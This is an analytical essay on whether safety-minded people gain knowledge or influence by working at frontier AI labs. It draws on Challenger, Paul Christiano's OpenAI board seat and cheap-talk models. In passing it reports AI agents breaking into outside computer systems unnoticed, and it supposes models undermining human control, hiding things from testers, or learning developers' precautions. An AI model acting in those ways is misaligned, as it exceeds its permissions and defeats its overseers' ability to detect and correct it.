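Rogero believes that people have already tried to influence labs from the inside and that the incentives against them were too strong. Many of OpenAI's safety-minded employees left, some because they weren't getting enough support, and he thinks those who remain have to limit their objections to keep their jobs.

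The influence argument needs less than Rogero's four conditions, which are conditions for turning a whole company around. He may well be right that newcomers won't meet all of them. But Nanda's typical improvement is one that nobody at the company minds, so there is no backlash to withstand, and someone who supports a senior colleague doesn't need a position of influence herself. One reader replied to Rogero that moving the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for a single person.

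Rogero replies that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that most of the labs' safety work helps them keep building bigger models or gives them an excuse to. If he is right, the improvements a company doesn't object to matter least, and an employee can't change the most important decision, which is whether to continue at all. Nanda and Shlegeris think that cheap improvements can remove a substantial part of the risk. They and Rogero disagree more about AI than about office politics, and someone's view of the influence argument will depend heavily on which side she takes.

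Joe Carlsmith agrees with much of what Rogero says, but in 2025 he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic and help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and says that no company has an adequate plan for preventing it. But he thinks labs are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as setting good standards for the industry, publishing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Some of these would help slow AI down, so he isn't convinced that people who want restraint must always work for it from outside the labs.

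He also says that he is "wary of impact stories" in which Anthropic does such things at significant cost to its commercial success. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. So he takes the incentives nearly as seriously as Rogero does. His case for joining relies mainly on what a company might do when safety is affordable, and on how well he suits one particular job.

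### Keeping one's own judgement

The danger that a lab will change its employees more than they change it is harder to dismiss, because it applies to small improvements as well as large ones. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, the campaigner Holly Elmore tells lab employees that they are "deluded" if they think they will be the ones to influence the company, and that they should quit. A commenter on the post argued more carefully that people tend to overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them, and that although almost everyone feels like a net influencer, net influence within any group must add up to zero.

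A new employee among thousands will probably absorb more opinions than she spreads, but she can still improve a decision. This is a problem only if she adopts the company's opinion on the question she came to influence. She may then win every argument because she no longer asks for anything the company doesn't want.

Money makes this more likely. Carlsmith observes that someone who influences a lab's safety decisions can directly affect the trade-off between safety and the value of her own shares. A reader on LessWrong asked why he was comfortable accepting shares at all, since he might lose a fortune if his work showed that a model was unsafe to release. Carlsmith intends to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave and can absorb a fall in the shares' value, though he admits that some risk remains. He had also published most of his central views on AI before he joined, so others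 can at least see whether they change.

Nanda thinks certain people can do a lot of good at less safety-minded labs, but many others largely can't. Those who can are good at getting things done in organisations, find their own opportunities, work comfortably with people they disagree with and think independently. He says he finds it somewhat hard to hold views very different from those around him, and that anyone no better at it than he is probably shouldn't go. His advice rules out a lot of people from the labs where, according to Shlegeris, an extra person would make the most difference.

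### Changes that don't make things safer

An employee may have influence and use it badly. According to Shah, people two or three years ago liked the idea of training models on more writing about AI alignment, so that the models could later help with alignment research. Most people he knows of now favour the opposite, because they worry that a model might learn from such writing how a malicious AI behaves or what precautions its developers plan to take against it. An adviser who persuaded her lab to add that material would have satisfied the first two premises and might have made its models more dangerous.

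Shah gives this as a reason for companies not to make binding safety promises. It is also a reason for safety staff to be modest about what they ask for. He thinks even a natural demand, such as testing every model before release, can backfire, because executives want to launch quickly, which puts testers under pressure to choose fast tests. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee said that many of the policies safety people push for, including some of his own, had been "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a pretence. These policies showed that a company was willing to make sacrifices, but did little directly to improve safety.

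This doesn't mean that safety staff usually get it wrong. But counting how often the company followed her advice tells an employee only how much influence she had. To learn whether that influence did any good, she would need to check later what happened as a result, and precautions against a catastrophe that hasn't occurred may have no observable result.

### Help for the rest of the lab

The influence also has to be worth more than the harm done by the job itself. 80,000 Hours revised its advice in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about work at frontier labs, and its review warns that people should probably avoid some roles. Carlsmith says that, to a first approximation, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever her institution is already doing, so if it does harm overall, she should expect to add to that harm. He thinks she can outweigh this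 if her own work pushes in a good direction. He therefore doesn't regard Anthropic's overall effect on the world as decisive for whether he should work there, though he believes, without being sure, that the effect is positive.

Safety work can also make models more capable, but Nanda doesn't think researchers should avoid all such work. He asks, "Does this differentially advance safety?", and thinks work that advanced both safety and capabilities a lot might be excellent. Rogero would reject that tradeoff. If nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, anything that brings one closer uses up time that people need, even if it also makes today's models better behaved.

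The influence therefore has to achieve more in some roles than in others. An engineer who makes training faster helps the lab speed up every working day, but she may get only one chance a year to change a decision, and she may fail. That one chance would have to produce a very good outcome to make up for the rest of her work. The ten people in Shlegeris's example spend all day on safety, so even a small influence might be enough.

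## How the two arguments get confused

People who discuss lab jobs often picture an employee with both inside knowledge and influence, which makes it easy to treat evidence that she has one as evidence that she has the other. But an employee may know something important about her lab's model without being able to change the launch date, and a colleague who can change the date may know nothing special. It helps to ask separately whether a person has inside information about a decision and whether she can change it.

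| | Can change the decision | Cannot change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the inside information** | Informed executive | Overruled safety researcher |
| **Lacks the inside information** | Board member or regulator who sees little of the lab's work | Outside commentator |

The table describes someone's position in relation to one decision at one time. A chief executive may know every test result for a new model but not know that a filter has been off for months. A commentator such as Zvi Mowshowitz may read everything a lab publishes and still have no say in a release.

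Board members can have less power than their title suggests. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in autumn 2023 for allegedly being dishonest. According to 80,000 Hours, he resumed control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. The board lacked the power to keep him out and, if the allegation was true, had also lacked reliable information. The employees had a great deal of influence over the outcome despite having no formal say in who ran the company.

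### Inferring power from access

An employee can read the test results and have lunch with the head of safety without having any effect on a release. *Ten people on the inside* avoids confusing access with influence, since Shlegeris assumes that his ten employees have access to the company's models but hardly any political capital.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page of advice for several kinds of reader, is less careful. It tells people who work at a frontier lab that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples are jobs in research, engineering, policy and operations. Many of these people probably have rare expertise, but working at a lab doesn't by itself give someone in operations rare influence over what the lab does.

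80,000 Hours supports the claim with three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led to "meaningful clarifications and commitments". This is evidence that employees can influence a lab, though they may not have needed secret information to raise concerns about politics. The other two examples are former employees. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the report *AI 2027*. They may have benefited from the knowledge or reputation they gained at OpenAI, but their later careers don't show that an employee can change OpenAI's decisions.

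Whether this is a confusion depends on what "influence" means. 80,000 Hours writes about people using their leverage "to shape the future of AI", and all three examples fit that broad description. Only one of them supports the narrower reading, in which employees influence their employer.

The older 80,000 Hours review separates the two claims more clearly. It discusses what people learn at a lab under career capital (the skills, connections and reputation that help someone later) and treats influence over the company as a possible bonus. It recommends good social skills for roles that do good through persuasion, which implies that other roles do good without it. It also suggests that an employee might act as part of the company's conscience by complaining, blowing the whistle or resigning, but warns that this probably won't make a difference in many cases. The review and the 2026 page can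 both be right, because someone who already works at a lab may as well use whatever influence she has, even if the hope of influence would have been a poor reason to join.

Pay can mislead people in the same way as access. In the comments on Holly Elmore's post against working at labs, one reader found it surprising that salaries were so high if safety-minded employees weren't really helping the companies. Will Aldred replied that these employees could be helping to build lucrative AI without making the company more safety-conscious. A high salary shows that the company values someone's work, but not necessarily her advice.

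### Inferring ignorance from defeat

Suppose a friend of Ana's hears that the lab launched the model on schedule and concludes that she can't have found anything serious. He is guessing what she knew from what the chief executive did. The chief executive might have understood her finding but cared more about a competitor's launch, or he might have read only the first page of her report.

When a lab ignores an adviser, that is sometimes weak evidence that the adviser had little to add. If the chief executive studied the finding, understood it and wanted the same things as Ana, his decision to go ahead suggests that he thought the danger was small. But her friend would have to know all that to draw this conclusion, and outsiders usually hear only that the lab went ahead.

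In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore makes a different leap, from having no influence on a lab to doing no good there. She argues that one person who joins a company of a thousand, with duties to investors and a race to win, has no chance of influencing it, and she concludes: "Your chance for positive marginal impact for AI Safety is not with the labs." But an employee might also do good by making a discovery that other researchers can use, or by learning something that she later takes to a government, and the size of the company doesn't prevent either.

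Elmore doesn't claim that insiders know little, however, and she is aware of the difference. She recalls that the early advice to join labs was mainly about making technical discoveries that universities couldn't afford to pursue, and she mentions influence on the industry's culture separately. In the comments she also supplies some of the argument missing from the post. She thinks people stay quiet about the dangers of AI because they have signed non-disclosure agreements, want a lab to hire them or defer to friends who work at one. If she is right, that is a serious objection to the knowledge argument, because people outside the labs can't benefit from knowledge that nobody shares with them.

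### Counting one benefit twice

Suppose a tester called Cleo finds a fault in a model and persuades the chief executive to spend a month fixing it, and the repair is worth 10 on some scale of safety. If either her finding or his trust in her had been missing, the whole 10 would have been lost. Her knowledge therefore made a difference of 10, and so did her influence, but the model is only 10 safer. If Cleo counts the repair under both "what I learned" and "what I changed", her job will look twice as valuable as it is.

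She can avoid this by listing results. If she later uses the same finding to improve another organisation's tests, that improvement is a separate benefit. If it is worth 3, the total is 13.

A commenter called calebp answered Elmore with a list of seven good reasons to work at an AI company. He separates knowledge from influence by listing "learning about the AI frontier from the best people in the field" and "steering an AI lab during crunch time" as different reasons. But he also lists influencing other employees' views and influencing how the company deploys powerful systems, which are both partly ways of steering it. Anyone who scored each reason and added up the scores would count some of the influence two or three times. He doesn't do this, and says only that the benefits are sometimes large and don't necessarily outweigh the downsides.

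The 80,000 Hours review quotes an anonymous adviser who tries to compare a new worker's effects on capabilities and safety. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add about a six-thousandth to the field's work on capabilities. The adviser thinks the benefits to safety are likely to be much larger. They include what the person learns and being better placed to "shape norms and organisational decisions". If the learning is useful only because it helps the person shape those decisions, it shouldn't be counted again. The passage leaves open whether it has other uses, so the adviser may not have made this mistake. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument for a different reason: people can use it to justify unethical work.

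Combining knowledge and influence is legitimate when a single result needs both. 80,000 Hours points out that working inside a lab gives someone who designs its safety policies more access to the people and systems the policies are for. If she can watch the testers at work, she will probably write rules they can follow. An executive may listen to an adviser because the adviser knows more. In both cases the knowledge argument and the influence argument support each other, but the better rule or decision is still only one benefit.

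### Changing the argument when challenged

Suppose a sceptic challenges the influence argument by saying that executives ignore their safety staff, and someone defending lab jobs replies that insiders learn how models are really trained. The sceptic says that most of this knowledge will be public in ten weeks, and the defender replies that someone sensible has to take part in the lab's decisions. Both replies are reasons to take the job, so the defender appears to be winning, but he hasn't answered either objection because each time he switched to the other argument.

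Switching to another reason is fine if the speaker admits it. Shlegeris does this in a comment that appears with *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*. He concedes that his case for working at careless companies doesn't apply to Anthropic, then adds that a job there might still make sense for someone who wants to do "safety research that can be exported". A reader can accept this argument about exporting research even if they reject the one about careless companies.

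Owen Cotton-Barratt's reply to Elmore's post can be mistaken for a change of argument. He wrote that working at a frontier lab can give people "a better platform" for talking about AI risk, because they gain expertise and outsiders can see that they have it. He was answering Elmore's claim that labs keep people silent, and a better platform is relevant to that claim. It would be a poor answer to her other claim, that one employee can't influence a company.

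Cotton-Barratt's example was a paper on safety and security that Google DeepMind had recently published. He thought it would have had much less effect on public discussion if an unaffiliated group had written it. This kind of influence may not require inside knowledge, since readers may pay attention to a lab's name even when an outsider could have worked out everything in the paper.

### The Challenger launch

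On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The engineers feared that the rubber O-rings would be too stiff to seal the boosters' joints quickly enough, and they didn't want to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier launch. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people aboard.

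The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that this was more complicated than a case of people who had knowledge but no influence.

The engineers' knowledge was important but incomplete. Roger Boisjoly had inspected hardware from the coldest flight and seen that soot had blown past the seals, leaving a larger and blacker mark than on a flight at 75°F. But the warmer flight had left soot too. When someone on the conference call with NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber recovered its shape. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, testified that the company normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening it was trying to prove that the motor would fail, which it couldn't do.

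The engineers also had some influence at first. Lund presented their advice to NASA, and the company's booster programme manager said he couldn't recommend a launch against it. George Hardy, a senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, was "appalled" but said he wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. At that point Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by sticking to its advice. Instead, its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

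This was an override, and Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer out. Unlike Boisjoly, Lund had a part in the decision. He also knew most of what the engineers knew, so he belongs in the same cell of the table as the informed executive, but he still agreed to the launch.

The officials with the most authority over the launch were in the opposite position to the engineers. Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at NASA, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, all testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night, shortly after the argument ended. He warned him that bad weather might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but didn't mention the seals because he thought his own level of management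 had settled the matter. Thomas said they wouldn't have launched if they had known, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead. Such statements are easier to make after a disaster, but Hardy's remark, made before the launch, also suggests that NASA took a contractor's objections seriously.

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard a little more. At about five in the morning he learned that some people at Thiokol had opposed launching below 53°F, but that the company now recommended launching. He concluded that the issue was resolved, assuming that someone had answered the engineers' worry when they had only been overruled. This wasn't entirely his fault, because his subordinates had told him that everyone agreed.

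The disaster is good evidence that engineers can know something vital and still lose the argument. But these engineers had convinced their own company, which backed them until about 10:30 that night, and they never got to speak to Aldrich, so the disaster is poor evidence that engineers can't influence a decision.

### Paul Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (9 September 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The Foundation confirmed his appointment but described a more limited role. He has a seat on the Foundation's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

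Christiano wasn't a complete outsider. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and evaluated frontier models for the US government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its predecessor.

Christiano's expertise therefore came long before his authority, and appears to be why he got it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, cited Christiano's government experience and technical judgement. But what Christiano knew about OpenAI from working there was about five years old, and testing a company's models for the government doesn't necessarily reveal how the company trains them or makes decisions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that AI agents might learn to undermine human control, and cited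 "public evidence from recent incidents". He may have known more than he could publish, but he most likely gained expertise first, then formal authority, and only then up-to-date inside information.

How much authority Christiano has is less clear. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee, it was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. According to Sizov (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that appears to draw on TechCrunch, the committee now has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive makes that decision, the committee can review it, and the board can reverse it, so "final" may mean that the committee can stop a release but doesn't have to approve every one. Christiano also has to persuade the other members.

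Taking the seat also limits his government work. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He will see one lab more closely, but he loses a way of learning about the others and his part in the government's assessment of them.

Even a well-placed director can learn only what somebody at the company has noticed. Raj (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems without its researchers knowing.

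Christiano doesn't treat his appointment as evidence that OpenAI is safe. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He hopes to provide "expertise and assistance" and wants people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His seat gives him a chance to influence a release, but to show that he had, someone would have to point to a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him.

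## When knowledge gives an adviser influence

A chief executive who knows less than his safety staff has a reason to listen to them. He may still not listen if he already knows enough to decide, or if he suspects that their goals differ from his. Economists have built simple models of both problems. The models leave out much of what happens in a real company, but they help to explain when knowledge brings influence, and how much.

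### What a warning is worth

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that people who are indifferent to risk usually measure the value of information in expected money. For people who care about risk, economists use either the gain in expected utility or the most that someone should pay for the information. An average cost is enough for a simple example.

Suppose Ana's lab is ready to release a new model that has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model would cause a loss of 100, on a scale that includes harm to the public. Delay would cause a loss of 10 and give the lab time to repair any flaw. Releasing a sound model would cause no loss. If the leadership knows only this, it will release the model, because the expected loss is 5 from release and 10 from delay.

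Suppose Ana has a test that always reveals whether the flaw is there. If it is, the leadership delays and loses 10. If it isn't, the leadership releases and loses nothing. The flaw is there one time in twenty, so the average loss is 0.5. Without the test it was 5, so the test is worth 4.5.

Let *p* be the chance of a flaw, *L* the loss from releasing a flawed model and *d* the loss from delay. When *pL* is less than *d*, the leadership would release the model without further information, and perfect information is worth *p*(*L* − *d*), which here is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. All of the gain comes from the one case in twenty in which Ana reports a flaw, because in the other nineteen the leadership would have released the model anyway.

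If the chance of a flaw were 20%, the leadership would delay without being asked. Ana would instead be useful because her all-clear would let the lab release on time in four cases out of five, cutting the average cost from 10 to 2. Her test is worth most, 9, when the chance is 10% and the leadership is indifferent between releasing and delaying. It is worth nothing to people who are already justifiably certain whether there is a flaw.

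All this assumes that the leadership believes Ana and acts on what she reports. Let *r* be the probability that it follows her warning when it would otherwise have released the model. If it doesn't, her finding may still get out through an outside route, such as a regulator. Let *q* be the probability that this changes the decision after the leadership has refused. The warning is then worth

4.5 × (*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*).

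If *r* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.1, the leadership follows the warning 40% of the time, and the outside route works in a tenth of the remaining cases, which adds 6 percentage points. The decision changes 46% of the time, so the warning is worth 2.07. If the leadership stops listening, *r* falls to zero and the warning is worth 0.45. If the outside route closes too, the warning is worth nothing for this decision, although Ana knows as much as before.

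The formula multiplies knowledge by influence. If the leadership already had Ana's results from somebody else, it would gain nothing from her advice, even if it followed it every time. A good outside route can also make up for leadership that doesn't listen. With *r* at zero and *q* at 0.5, the warning is worth 2.25, slightly more than when the leadership listened 40% of the time and the outside route was weak.

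The formula treats *r* and *q* as independent, but they may not be. A chief executive who expects a regulator to find out may take the warning more seriously, which would raise *r*. Or he may withhold the next test results from Ana, leaving her with no warning to give.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose Ana's test catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. Delay makes sense only when the chance of a flaw is above 10%. About 30% of her warnings are correct, so a warning easily justifies a delay, and the test is worth 2.65 if the leadership follows it. But if she raises the alarm for half of all sound models, fewer than 8% of her warnings are correct, and a leadership that understood these figures would release the model despite her warning. Her warnings would then be worthless, even though she still caught 80% of flaws. This is one reason for Neel Nanda's advice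 that a safety expert should say when a fear is exaggerated.

### Who really decides

Ana's influence on the release, *r*, has so far been a number chosen for the example. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives one account of what might determine *r*. It explains how someone with no right to make a decision can end up making it.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one project or none. There are at least three projects, and all of them look alike until someone investigates. Each person investigates separately and learns either everything or nothing. Each has a favourite project, and each would be badly hurt by at least one of the others, so nobody wants to choose blindly. The boss has formal authority, which leads to three possible results:

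- If the boss has learned about the projects, he chooses his own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends.
- If only the subordinate has learned about them, she recommends her favourite and the boss approves it, because he might pick something worse by himself. She then has real authority.
- If both are ignorant, they do nothing.

The boss approves her choice in the second case only because it is likely to be good for him as well. Aghion and Tirole measure this with α, the share of his best possible profit that he can expect from her favourite project. If α is 0.8, he can expect four fifths of that profit by letting her choose, which is much better than getting nothing. In their basic model α is always above zero, so an ignorant boss always approves her choice. If her favourite project were likely to harm him, he would have no reason to approve it, however much she knew.

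Let *E* be the probability that the boss learns about the projects and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. She has real authority when she is informed and he isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The boss's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of his investigation,

where *B* is his profit from his favourite project. The first term covers the times when he decides for himself, and the second covers the times when he relies on her.

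Suppose the boss has a 20% chance of finding out for himself and the subordinate has an 80% chance. She has real authority 64% of the time. If he takes more interest and raises his chance to 70%, her share falls to 24%, even though she knows as much as before. He now overrules her in many cases where he would once have accepted her advice.

She may also work less. Her effort benefits her only when the boss is uninformed, so she investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the boss's chance of learning about the projects and *b* is what she gains from her favourite one. If effort costs her *e*²/2 and *b* is 1, her own chance of learning about them, *e*, equals 1 − *E*. When the boss's chance rises to 70%, hers falls to 30%, and she has real authority only 9% of the time. The boss, in turn, investigates less when she is likely to know the answer and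 when he expects to like her choice.

An adviser who loses real authority can still change decisions. If Ana shows the chief executive evidence of a flaw and he delays because he understands it, he has kept real authority, but she has still changed his decision. The better Rohin Shah informs the executives at Google DeepMind, the less they have to take his word for. That is a loss only if they would use the information to do something he thinks is wrong.

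An adviser may hold back what she knows if she expects her boss to use it in ways she doesn't want. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate with early findings that would make it easier for the boss to investigate. If she shares them, he is more likely to make the choice himself, so she gives up some chance of getting her favourite project. Let *e* be her chance of finding the answer herself, and β the share of her best outcome that she can expect when he chooses. In the basic model, she shares the findings if β is greater than *e*. If *e* is 80%, she shares when β is 0.9 but not when it is 0.5. A safety researcher who expects executives to use her half-finished results against her may likewise wait until her report is complete, so the executives learn about a possible problem later than they could have.

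Several other things increase a subordinate's real authority in this model. A boss with too many people to supervise can't investigate every proposal. If a decision is urgent, he may check the proposal only briefly or approve it without checking. A boss may also try to earn a reputation for interfering only in important matters, because subordinates work harder when they expect to get their way.

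These results are less encouraging for safety staff than they seem. In the model, nothing happens if nobody knows anything, but at a lab with a launch date, the release usually goes ahead unless someone stops it. The proposal a busy chief executive receives may also come from the team that wants to launch, and if he approves it without checking, that team has real authority. Urgency helps Ana only if the lab can't release an AI model without her recommendation.

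A boss who interferes only in important matters also leaves his staff influence over less important ones. A safety team might choose its own projects and have most of its small requests granted, while the chief executive studies every major release himself. The team's success with small safeguards would then be weak evidence that it could delay a launch.

### Advice from someone who wants something different

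In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss either trusts his subordinate's choice or knows enough to make his own. A chief executive may instead believe that Ana knows more than he does but exaggerates, so he has to interpret what she says in light of what she wants.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and sends them a message. The decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending one doesn't itself affect either person's payoff and the decision-maker can't check it. Crawford and Sobel show that, in equilibrium, the adviser divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two people's preferences are, the better informed the decision-maker can be. *Corrigendum to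 Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirms the theorem.

Suppose a model needs between zero and ten weeks of extra safety work, with every length equally likely, and Ana knows how long it needs. The chief executive wants to delay by exactly that long, while Ana, who worries more about accidents, always wants one week more. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one they want.

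If the chief executive believed whatever number Ana gave him, she would add a week. He would expect this and subtract a week, so she would have a reason to add two, and so on. He therefore can't rely on any exact figure from her. But Ana can truthfully tell him whether the model needs less or more than three weeks. If she says less, he delays by a week and a half, the average for that range. If she says more, he delays by six and a half weeks. When the right answer is exactly three weeks, Ana wants four, which is halfway between those two delays, so she doesn't mind which he chooses. She prefers the short delay when the right answer is lower and the long one when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie.

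Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, works through the general version on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision-maker wants an action equal to the true state, θ, and the adviser wants θ + *b*. (Here *b* is the gap between their preferences, not the subordinate's gain in Aghion and Tirole's model.) If the adviser can say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at *c*, the decision-maker responds with *c*/2 or (1 + *c*)/2. At the dividing line the adviser must be indifferent, so her ideal action, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between these two responses. This gives

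*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

At *b* = 0.1 the dividing line is 0.3, which corresponds to Ana's three weeks, and no equilibrium has more than two intervals. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the interval for a "low" message disappears, so no informative advice is possible. The table converts the results back into weeks and measures uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

| How much longer a delay Ana wants | The most she can convey about the right delay | Share of the chief executive's uncertainty removed |
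|---|---|---|
| The same delay | The exact figure | All |
| Half a week longer | Under 1.3 weeks, between 1.3 and 4.7, or over 4.7 | 81% |
| One week longer | Under or over 3 weeks | 63% |
| Two weeks longer | Under or over 1 week | 27% |
| Two and a half weeks longer, or more | Nothing | None |

In the last row, Ana still knows exactly how much work the model needs. The chief executive knows that she knows, but he delays by five weeks whatever she says.

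Executives who consider a safety adviser too cautious learn more from her reassurances than from her warnings, because they expect her to lean towards warning them. When Ana wants one extra week, "this one is nearly ready" narrows the answer to a range of three weeks, but "this one is dangerous" narrows it only to a range of seven. If she has never told them that a model was nearly ready, they have little basis for taking her warnings seriously.

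Wolitzky points out that an adviser's messages carry no information if the adviser wants the same answer to a yes-or-no question whatever the facts are. This is true of an employee who thinks the lab should release nothing. She may be right to oppose a particular launch, but her opposition doesn't help the executives tell that launch apart from the others.

In the model, both people know the size of the gap. In a real company, the executives have to guess, and they may think Ana is more cautious than she is and discount her warnings too heavily. She can't correct this by saying that she wants what they want, since an adviser who wanted something else would say the same.

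Ana may have more influence if she compares options than if she rates each one. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy one but doesn't care which. The buyer can't trust her if she says that both are excellent, but he can trust her about which is better, because she gains nothing by misleading him about that. Her comparison raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds and leaves both of them better off. Ana might likewise be more convincing about which of two safeguards the lab needs first than about how dangerous the model is. However, Wolitzky warns that this kind of result may not hold if the adviser slightly prefers one option, and a researcher may well prefer the safeguard her own team invented.

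A chief executive can also ask more than one person. In some versions of the model with two advisers, he learns the whole truth by comparing their reports and responding to any disagreement with a decision that both would hate. Wolitzky says it isn't necessarily realistic to assume he would do this, and few executives would deliberately make a bad decision to punish their staff. But if the product and safety teams separately give the same account of a flaw, it is easier to believe because their interests differ.

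*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory tests of Crawford and Sobel's model. As predicted, subjects passed on less information when their preferences diverged, and their average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But their messages revealed more of the truth than the model predicts. Safety staff may therefore be able to convey some information even when the model implies that they can't, though choosing numbers in a laboratory is very different from arguing about a launch with colleagues who have money at stake.

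### Letting the adviser decide

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a boss gains by delegating a decision to a better-informed subordinate as long as their goals don't differ too much compared with the boss's own uncertainty. A chief executive who thinks Ana is too cautious would therefore often do better to let her decide than to hear her advice and decide himself.

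In the example with the weeks, if Ana chooses the delay, it is always one week too long for the chief executive, a squared error of 1. If he decides after hearing her advice, his average squared error is about 3.1, because her messages are so vague. Even when she wants two and a half extra weeks and can tell him nothing useful, delegation gives an error of 6.25, compared with 8.3 if he guesses. He is better off keeping the decision only if she wants at least 2.9 extra weeks. Dessein adds that a boss who delegates but keeps a veto typically does worse than one who simply delegates, unless the conflict is extreme.

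Labs don't generally do this with releases, and the model doesn't show that they should. It assumes that Ana knows everything relevant to the decision, but a chief executive may know about a competitor's plans, a contract or a problem in another department. That knowledge would go unused if he handed over the decision. The calculation also covers only his interests. If Ana's extra caution is right for the public, the case for letting her decide is stronger than the calculation shows.

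An intermediary can sometimes change the result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a junior official who advises a minister through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the senior may filter the information in a way that makes honest reporting easier for the junior, and for some degrees of disagreement the minister then does better by listening than by delegating. A manager in Anca Dragan's position at Google DeepMind, who hears the safety team's concerns but also has to release a product, might make a warning more credible than the team could alone, although she might also block some warnings.

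Weak influence can also reduce an adviser's knowledge. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the adviser must pay to acquire her information. She then doesn't gather details she would have reason to withhold. A safety researcher might similarly skip an expensive test if she expects the executives to hear only "safe" or "unsafe" whatever it finds. If she can use the detailed result for her own research, she still has a reason to run the test.

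### Evidence, reputation and threats to leave

A decision-maker can often check what his adviser tells him, though Crawford and Sobel assume he can't. Ana may have a transcript in which the model breaks into another computer, and an engineer who doubts the result can run the test again. Such evidence can persuade a chief executive who thinks Ana is much too cautious, because he no longer has to trust her.

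*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. In the simplest of those models, people gain nothing by withholding it. Suppose everyone knows that Ana has tested an AI model and wants its launch delayed longer. She will show the executives any result that makes the model look worse. If she shows them nothing, they conclude that she found nothing bad, so she does best to show even a mildly worrying result. Likewise, if a product team that wants to launch says nothing about a test, the executives should suspect that the model did badly.

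This reasoning fails if the executives don't know which tests people have run, or if a danger is real but hard to demonstrate. Roger Boisjoly was worried about Challenger's seals but couldn't quantify his concern. Many concerns about AI are similarly hard to demonstrate, since an experienced tester may suspect that a model is hiding something before she has a transcript that proves it. When she does have proof, it can also persuade a regulator who has never met her, so checkable evidence may raise both *r* and *q*.

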